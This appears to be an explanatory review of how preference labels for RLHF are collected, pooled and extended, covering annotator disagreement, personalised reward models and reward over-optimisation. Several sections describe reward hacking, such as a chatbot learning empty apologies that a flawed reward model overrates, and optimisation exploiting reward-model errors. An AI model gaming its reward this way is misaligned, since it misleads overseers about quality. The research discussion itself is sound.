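With 100 labels of each type, a gap between 90% accuracy on software and 30% on letters would be obvious, but reliably telling 65% from 55% takes about 370 of each. If annotators agree with each other only 63% of the time, a difference between two types looks about half its true size, and finding it takes about four times as many labels unless several people judge each pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that conditions affecting many annotators at once can also push their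 labels in the same direction, and an audit by those annotators wouldn't detect this.

A developer could test whether the probe's errors do more harm than random ones by training one model with DPO on 50,000 probe labels and another on 50,000 of HH-RLHF's human labels. About 12% of the human labels would be flipped at random, which by the arithmetic above would make them roughly as accurate as the probe's. If the model trained on human labels were clearly better, the probe's errors would be doing more harm. If the two were equally poor, DPO's sensitivity to noise would more likely explain the shortfall. Galatolo and Beloucif didn't run this comparison. In a similar test of their unsupervised labels, Wen and colleagues found that the method's own errors did less harm than random ones, the opposite of what critics would expect.

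## Do a few people's judgements hold for other people?

A machine could perfectly reproduce the seed annotators' judgements and still be wrong about other people's. Developers who pool labels assume that annotators apply roughly the same standard and that most disagreement between them is noise. Critics reply that much of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste, circumstances or values. If they are right, 500 seed labels reflect the views of the people who gave them, and spreading those labels over 50,000 pairs makes the views look like a consensus.

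### How a 40% minority disappears

Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and a pool contains 10,000 pairs with one answer of each kind. If people labelled the pool, about 4,000 labels would favour the long answer. A method that gives each pair its most likely label would pick the short answer for all 10,000, so the labels would no longer reflect the minority's preference.

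A model scores higher on label accuracy if it always predicts the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, always picking it matches a random person's label 60% of the time. Picking it in a random 60% of pairs would also reflect the minority's preference, but would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of labels.

Soft labels avoid part of the problem by recording each pair as a 60% preference for the short answer. A reward model trained on them learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, instead of widening the gap for as long as training continues. But the chatbot may still drop the minority's style. If DPO's constant is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, a gap of 0.41 makes the short answer about 58 times as likely as the long one, so the chatbot writes the short answer 98% of the time.

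A soft label also leaves out who prefers what. A 60% preference could mean that everyone wavers, or that two groups have firm, opposite preferences. A chatbot could satisfy both groups by adapting to each user, but the label doesn't show that the groups exist.

### What a reward model learns from pooled preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

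In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant gives customers an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour the response that leaves it out.

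Comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also prove that an ordinary reward model trained on pooled comparisons does rank responses by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response.

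In general, the reward model follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average share of wins against the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that people compare all pairs equally often.) Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
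| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the pool had contained only A and B, A would have come first. The other responses in the pool can therefore affect which of two responses the reward model ranks higher, even if every label is correct.

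Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined labels followed two different instructions.

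Ranking responses by the bottom of their range gives more weight to objections. In a second version of the method, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32% to 13%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. However, the hidden context in these tests was the instruction rather than the annotator. A low r² also doesn't show whether people belong to different groups or are just inconsistent.

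### Groups of annotators in PRISM

PRISM is a better test of differences between people because it records the backgrounds of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by participants' location and age, and found that probes on pretrained models worked about as well on these groups as on standard datasets. Alignment (further training on instructions and preferences) widened the gap between the average activations for preferred and rejected responses by up to 40% on standard datasets, but mostly erased it on PRISM. The researchers conclude that a model aligned with one set of preferences is unfit to judge by another.

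However, a smaller gap between averages doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the information. On the standard datasets, the gap widened after alignment, but probe accuracy usually changed by less than 3 points.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tested whether a probe could help adapt a chatbot to one group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained the probe on 500 of the group's labels, used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole of PRISM, and trained chatbots on the probe's labels. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on all the human labels from the group. An LLM judge might have applied other people's preferences, so they measured how closely each chatbot's answers resembled the group's reference answers, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The table gives the similarity for the probe method minus the similarity for training on the human labels.

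| Model | DPO | IPO | CPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.006 | +0.058 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.001 | +0.006 | +0.023 | +0.013 |

The probe method scored higher in six of the eight cases, though the paper's text says seven. The largest gain, which the paper gives as 29%, is a rise from about 0.20 to 0.26 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge that this kind of similarity measures subject and style more than quality.

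The probe method also had far more text to train on, because its pairs came from all of PRISM. A second probe, trained on 500 labels from PRISM participants of all kinds, would have shown whether it mattered that the labels came from this group. That comparison wasn't made, so the gains may have little to do with what young Africans prefer. Nobody from the group evaluated the chatbots, and Galatolo and Beloucif say such an evaluation wasn't feasible without access to the original communities. They also warn that if the seed labels come only from a community's most accessible or vocal members, the method will spread that subgroup's biases.

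### Describing each person as a mixture

Instead of choosing groups in advance, a developer can record who gave each label and let a program find out which people are alike. Recommender systems do this when they predict one person's taste in films from other people's ratings. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the idea to reward models. Their model learns a few reward functions R₁ to R_B that everyone shares, and gives person i a score for each response of

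r_i = w_i1 R₁ + w_i2 R₂ + … + w_iB R_B

The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose R₁ rewards detail and R₂ rewards plain language. Response a scores 2 for detail and 0 for plainness, and response b scores 0 for detail and 3 for plainness. Someone who gives detail a weight of 0.8 and plainness 0.2 prefers a, which totals 1.6 against 0.6 for b. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers b, which totals 2.1 against 0.6 for a.

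Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the program keeps the functions fixed and learns only the weights, which may take only a few comparisons. This is a low-rank model, because a few patterns generate the whole table of people's scores. It assumes that everyone's preferences are a mixture of the same few patterns. If none of the patterns captures a person's taste, the model gives that person the nearest mixture. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) relies on a similar shared structure, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many shared parameters and few personal ones.

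Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with about four examples per person, compared with 62.5% for a single pooled model. These figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the released code that put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected responses, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. When they fixed the bug, accuracy in their own runs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model they had started with. They report that LoRe's developers told them in private correspondence that the bug affected the published numbers.

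### How much the personal part adds

Eldagla and colleagues built their own low-rank model, in which each person's weights are the sum of a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. They used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a typical 225 comparisons each. Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The common part alone was about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model, even for people whose judgements were not used in training. Adjusting the common part to a new person with five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

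Another test compared two models for predicting each person's choices, one fitted to that person and the other to a different, randomly chosen person. If people had distinct tastes that the method could detect, their own models should have done better. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. For artificial users with deliberately different tastes, it was about 40 points.

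This supports pooling, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that average accuracy can hide errors about a small minority. If 2% of people disagree with the rest on a tenth of cases, predicting those disagreements perfectly raises average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is about as large as the variation between the runs.

The other concerns the embeddings, which came from a reward model that had already learned from other people's preferences. If Galatolo and Beloucif are right about alignment, that earlier training may have removed the differences the method was meant to find. Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to PRISM's embeddings and recovered them, but this shows only that the method can find differences that the embeddings contain. They say their results don't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

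### Spreading one person's labels over a shared pool

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, combine a low-rank model with self-training, so that one pool of single responses can provide different pseudo-labels for different people. The method has five steps:

1. Train the low-rank model on everyone's labelled pairs, with a penalty on the square of each pair's average score. The scores 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another, would ideally both become 0.5 and −0.5. This puts different prompts on a common scale, which SSPO's threshold lacked.
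2. For each person, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the person would choose a response with that score.
3. Apply each person's curve to responses in the pool. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a probability above 0.8 makes a response "winning" for that person, and one below 0.2 makes it "losing". Responses in between get no label.
4. Restart the model from random values and train it on the human labels and pseudo-labels together. The human labels get 60–80% of the weight in the main experiments.
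5. Repeat from step 3 with the new model and refitted curves.

The method assumes that each person is a mixture of a few patterns and that a person's curve holds for every prompt. Xu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with simulated users and two with real ones. Reddit TLDR had 40 people and a pool of about 150,000 summaries. Chatbot Arena had 38 people and a pool built from 3,166 comparisons. Its participants gave 25 labels each, or 12 if they were new to the model. The table shows average accuracy for familiar and new people. MRM, a competing method, learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly to each person.

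| Dataset | One model for everyone | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse (simulated) | 81.7% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 labels per familiar person | 63.8% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.2% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |

LoRe beat the single model by 10 points with simulated users but by less than 1 point on Chatbot Arena. The simulated users suit LoRe unusually well because each is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, the structure a low-rank model assumes. PerSPL beat the best competitor on the two real datasets by 0.6 to 2.2 points, depending on the setting. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between five runs, but not how the results might differ with other people.

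The pseudo-labels account for only part of PerSPL's accuracy. On Reddit TLDR, they added 1.3 to 1.8 points for familiar people and 0 to 0.6 for new ones. Without the penalty in step 1, the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for familiar people by about 6 points. The confidence rule hardly mattered in the one setting where Xu and colleagues varied it, since labelling nearly every response lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points.

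### Telling noise from group differences

Some judgements probably are widely shared, such as whether an answer addresses the question, while others depend on a person's income, religion or sense of humour. A developer can find out which judgements are shared by having several people from each group judge the same cases, then comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them. If the groups judged different cases, one group may agree more only because its cases were easier.

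Suppose two groups are equally consistent, all cases are equally hard, and people answer independently. If w is the agreement within groups and b the agreement between them, the two majorities differ on a share of cases equal to

(w − b) / (2w − 1)

| Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups | Cases on which the majorities differ |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 75% | 65% | 20% |
| 75% | 51% | 48% |
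| 63% | 63% | 0% |

If the two groups are large and equal in size, the last two rows both give an overall agreement of 63%, the figure reported for HH-RLHF. That figure could therefore come from people applying one standard inconsistently, or from two groups that disagree on almost half of all cases. Even if people agree as often between groups as within them, their disagreements may still reflect individual taste. A developer can separate taste from carelessness by asking the same people about the same cases again some weeks later.

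Having two people from each of two groups judge 100 cases takes 400 judgements, which is most of a small project's budget, and would barely be enough to detect a 10-point gap between the groups. If the groups do differ, spreading their labels separately leaves fewer seeds for each group. Dividing 500 labels among five groups gives 100 per group, and Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe method's results started to improve only above about 100 labels.

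## Do the labels hold for cases people did not or cannot judge?

Even if the seed annotators' judgements hold for everyone else, they cover only the responses the annotators saw. Developers use those judgements to label responses well beyond that set. People could have judged some of these but didn't, such as the responses a chatbot writes after another week of training. Others, such as a long proof or a large program, are too hard for people to judge reliably.

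### How training moves a model away from the seeds

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so a chatbot in training soon writes responses that were rare among those people judged. The reward model still scores these responses, and training reinforces those with high scores even when the scores are wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

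An ordinary test could easily miss such a fault. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an empty apology, and the reward model scores these above everything else. A test on 200 pairs has about a two-thirds chance of containing none. Suppose a developer then uses best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen response contains an empty apology 1% of the time when N is 10, 63% when N is 1,000 and 99% when N is 5,000. The score keeps rising with N, but quality rises only at first, while the reward model is choosing among ordinary responses, and then falls as responses with empty apologies are chosen more often.

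Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human annotators and optimising against smaller reward models trained on its labels. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by the KL divergence, K. To calculate K, divide the optimised model's probability for a response by the original model's, take the logarithm, and average over the optimised model's responses. For best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The true reward, as scored by the large model, first rose in proportion to √K and then declined.

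Errors in a reward model do harm only when they favour the responses that training makes more common. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

### How far a few judgements can take a model

The 2022 work didn't find a clear rule for how the number of human comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People make M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the original model is then at most

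σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula limits the gain because a model that stays close to the original can't pick out very rare responses. The other term reflects what people have seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of n draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

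If every response is relevant (p = 1), 500 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ and 50,000 allow 4.8σ. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the maximum gain by less than 30%. Aouad and colleagues also advise letting K grow roughly as log(pM), which is about 6 for 500 comparisons and 11 for 50,000. Optimising harder than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The ceiling applies however a developer uses the comparisons, so in this model 50,000 pseudo-labels computed from 500 comparisons can't raise it above 3.7σ. This limit is too pessimistic for real data because the model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out any help from similarity between cases or from pretraining.

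The predicted growth fits experiments well. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, while a straight line explained 57.1%. Plain log M fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot or use human preferences. They also found each peak by using the true reward, which a developer with 500 labels can't do.

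### When the more accurate judge trains the worse model

Developers usually choose a labeller by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether the most accurate labeller is also the best one for training. They trained LLM judges of five sizes to compare short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The labels came from a larger reference judge trained on Reddit users' votes.

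On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the reference more often at every size than the judges that did not write out their reasoning. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train story-writing models. At each step, the model wrote pairs of new stories, a judge chose between them, and DPO updated the model. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the non-reasoning judge reached the higher peak rating from the reference.

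Training on the reference's labels raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The story model that learned from this improved judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a story model that learned from the untrained judge was rated higher, at 542, even though its judge was 23 points less accurate.

The rise and fall is better established than the ranking of the two kinds of judge. Like the winning judges, the reference judge gives verdicts without reasoning and learned by the same method, so it may share their biases. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive.

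### Refreshing the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the current model's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In place of human annotators, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round.

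In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once K passed about 200. K grows much faster under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N sampling, so this value isn't comparable with the figures above. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at that value of K. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest round's labels, so the improvement didn't come only from having more labels. Training on the labels from all rounds worked best.

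Even with refreshing, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, because a model that had already over-optimised recovered poorly. A developer who waits for visible damage before collecting new labels may therefore be too late.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert judgements are needed to train a model on tasks that no program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. Each model also served as its own reward model. A stronger model, Claude Opus, stood in for the human expert, giving written feedback and a score. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements, and the resulting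 gain was counted as full improvement.

| What the reward model received | Stories: share of full improvement | Plans: share of full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert feedback, refreshed during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on expert feedback, refreshed during training | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

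Written feedback was more useful than scores. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores began to fail within 200 steps of every refresh, although it had as many judgements as the most expensive version in the table. Training on the written feedback alone worked as well as training on both. An annotator who explains one choice may therefore help a small project more than one who makes several choices without explaining them.

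Ye and Benton found that sending the expert the responses on which the reward model's scores varied most, or those on which its scores differed most from the expert's, improved the rubrics no more than sending random responses. They also found that the reward model's scores could still correlate with the expert's while the chatbot was getting worse. A positive correlation on a sample of current responses therefore doesn't guarantee that the next stretch of training is safe.

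Even with these reductions, the fine-tuning version that needed the fewest expert judgements began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each refresh, well above a limit of 500. In addition, the expert was a language model, and each method was run only once or twice.

### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Fresh labels don't help if people can't judge the new responses either. An annotator who can't follow a proof may simply prefer the more confident one. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the hope that a capable model trained on such flawed labels will nevertheless become better than the people or models that supplied them. Researchers test it with a small model in the role of the person:

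1. Train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label new cases, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train an identical larger model on the correct labels, to find the ceiling.

The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

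*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The supervisor, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was right on 74.03% of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 75.74%, and the ceiling was 79.34%. The student recovered 1.71 of the 5.31 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 32%.

When Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, reward modelling was one of its weakest areas, and students typically recovered about a tenth of the gap. Newer results are often better but vary widely. On interactive tasks, students that learned from a weaker model's imperfect attempts recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling's performance, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025). With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the Llama students of Le and colleagues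 recovered between 32% and 146% on six preference datasets, but Qwen students did worse than their supervisors on three of the six.

Some of these percentages mean little because the supervisor was already close to the ceiling. On the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF, the Qwen supervisor was only 0.26 points below the ceiling, so a gain of 0.45 points counts as recovering 173% of that gap. Tao and Li's weak-teacher study also left little gap to recover, since machine labels and human labels were about equally useful. Accuracy in points is easier to interpret in such cases.

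A student can also do well on the kind of data it learned from and fail elsewhere. The student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 54.4% on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs. The same model scored 61.0% there when trained instead on HelpSteer3's correct labels, and 72.6% when trained on HH-RLHF's own. So 6.6 points of the shortfall came from the weak labels and 11.7 from the change of dataset. Averaged over all the pairings that Le and colleagues tested, the weak labels lowered the score by 1.2 points and the change of dataset lowered it by 5.2.

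Better labels on the old cases would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect differences in labeling rather than errors by the method, since the datasets followed different annotation rules and GPT-4 labeled one of them.

Le and colleagues' own method penalises the student when its internal activations drift from those of the pretrained model. This raised the HH-RLHF score from 54.4% to 61.2% and reduced the average drop in score caused by weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. The result supports the view that a pretrained model already represents much of what people prefer, and that careless training on a narrow dataset can damage that representation. However, one Qwen student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

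A small model is also a doubtful stand-in for a human supervisor. Pretraining on human writing exposes a student model to many human misconceptions, which it may imitate more easily than a small model's odd mistakes. Results with small supervisors could therefore overstate how well students would perform with human ones.

### Learning only from cases that people can judge

A developer can collect good labels on easy cases, rather than poor labels on hard ones, and hope that the model applies the same standard to the hard cases. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, people might check short calculations, and a model trained on their verdicts might then check long ones.

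On easy cases, "correct" and "looks correct to a careful person" produce the same labels, so five hundred seed labels from those cases can't show which one the annotators meant. If a model learns the second, it will still do well on every test made of easy cases, and its mistakes will appear only on cases that fool people.

Unsupervised elicitation avoids human labels altogether. Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for labels that fit together according to the model, is one such method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches. They argue that earlier benchmarks made these methods look too reliable, because truth was the most prominent feature of the data, the training sets were balanced, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of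 these properties and ran several methods on Llama 3.1 models with no post-training:

- **Prompting:** the model judges whether a claim is true, either with no examples or with examples that it labelled itself in earlier rounds. The second version is a cheaper relative of Internal Coherence Maximization.
- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS):** a probe reads the model's activations for a claim followed by "True" and for the same claim followed by "False". Training looks for a direction in which the two outputs are confident and opposite.
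- **Principal component analysis (PCA):** the probe uses the direction in which the activations for the two versions differ most from claim to claim.
- **Easy-to-hard probe:** an ordinary probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the CCS probe's outputs for the two versions of a claim, the loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that a claim either has or lacks can produce a low loss, including whether the claim agrees with an authority.

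### Three features of hard cases

A feature unrelated to the truth seems to reduce the methods' accuracy more when it is more prominent to the model. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed most by less than 2.

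Asking for the right property in the prompt often failed too. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On news comments, most methods labelled toxicity about as well as or better than sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

**Imbalanced training sets.** A developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter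 Llama. That probe isn't trained on the imbalanced data, so the imbalance can't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67.

On maths solutions, the effect of the imbalance depended on its direction. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong. The second result surprised the researchers, and it shows how hard it is to predict from the data alone whether one of these methods will work.

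**Questions without an answer.** For this test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and put the value judgements in between. If G is the set of scores on maths and P the set on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, the measure of relative confidence is

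½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

When the averages are equal, relative confidence is 90% if the maths scores have a variance of 9 and the political scores a variance of 1, and 50% if the variances are the same. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. The methods scored questions with no correct answer nearly as decisively as arithmetic. A developer who keeps only the most confident pseudo-labels would therefore keep many that have no basis.

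### How far the two hopes helped

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first trains one probe on both the CCS loss for the hard cases and the correct labels for the easy ones. The hard cases should reveal which features the model represents, and the easy labels should rule out the irrelevant ones. The second uses an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. The probes are weighted either by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy cases.

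The best result was on the political statements, where only ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. On the other two challenges, the remedies sometimes beat the older methods, but neither was reliable on any of the three.

Two choices in the experiments favoured the unsupervised methods. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and they read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Neither is possible on a task without known answers, so the methods might perform worse there.

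The study didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might work better. Its easy labels were only about the sizes of numbers. Easy cases closer to the hard task might also work better, although adding other simple datasets made little difference in an early trial on maths.

### A test that could separate the positions

Some methods have succeeded on ordinary benchmarks. Internal Coherence Maximization did well even on a task where people did little better than guessing, so labels can evidently hold for cases that the available annotators can't judge. But adding one sentence about a professor to otherwise unchanged problems lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about a task where nobody knows which misleading features are present. Relying on such a score is also more dangerous there, because a failure may go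 unnoticed without an answer key.

An informative test needs questions that ordinary annotators often get wrong but whose answers can be established another way, such as medical questions with a common misconception or forecasts whose outcomes are known later. Suppose annotators are right on 800 of 1,000 such questions. One labeller reproduces their answers exactly, while another makes mistakes on a random 20% of questions. Both score 80% overall, but on the 200 questions that the annotators got wrong, the first scores zero and the second about 80%.

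The seed labels should come only from questions the annotators find easy, and the pool should include unanswerable questions and a realistic share of rare cases. The experts' answers are still needed because an audit of the easy questions is valid only for easy ones. The developers should fix every setting before seeing the experts' answers, including which end of a probe's scale counts as true. They should also train a chatbot on the labels and have the experts judge its new responses, because a labeller that does well on the original questions can still mislabel what the chatbot learns to write.
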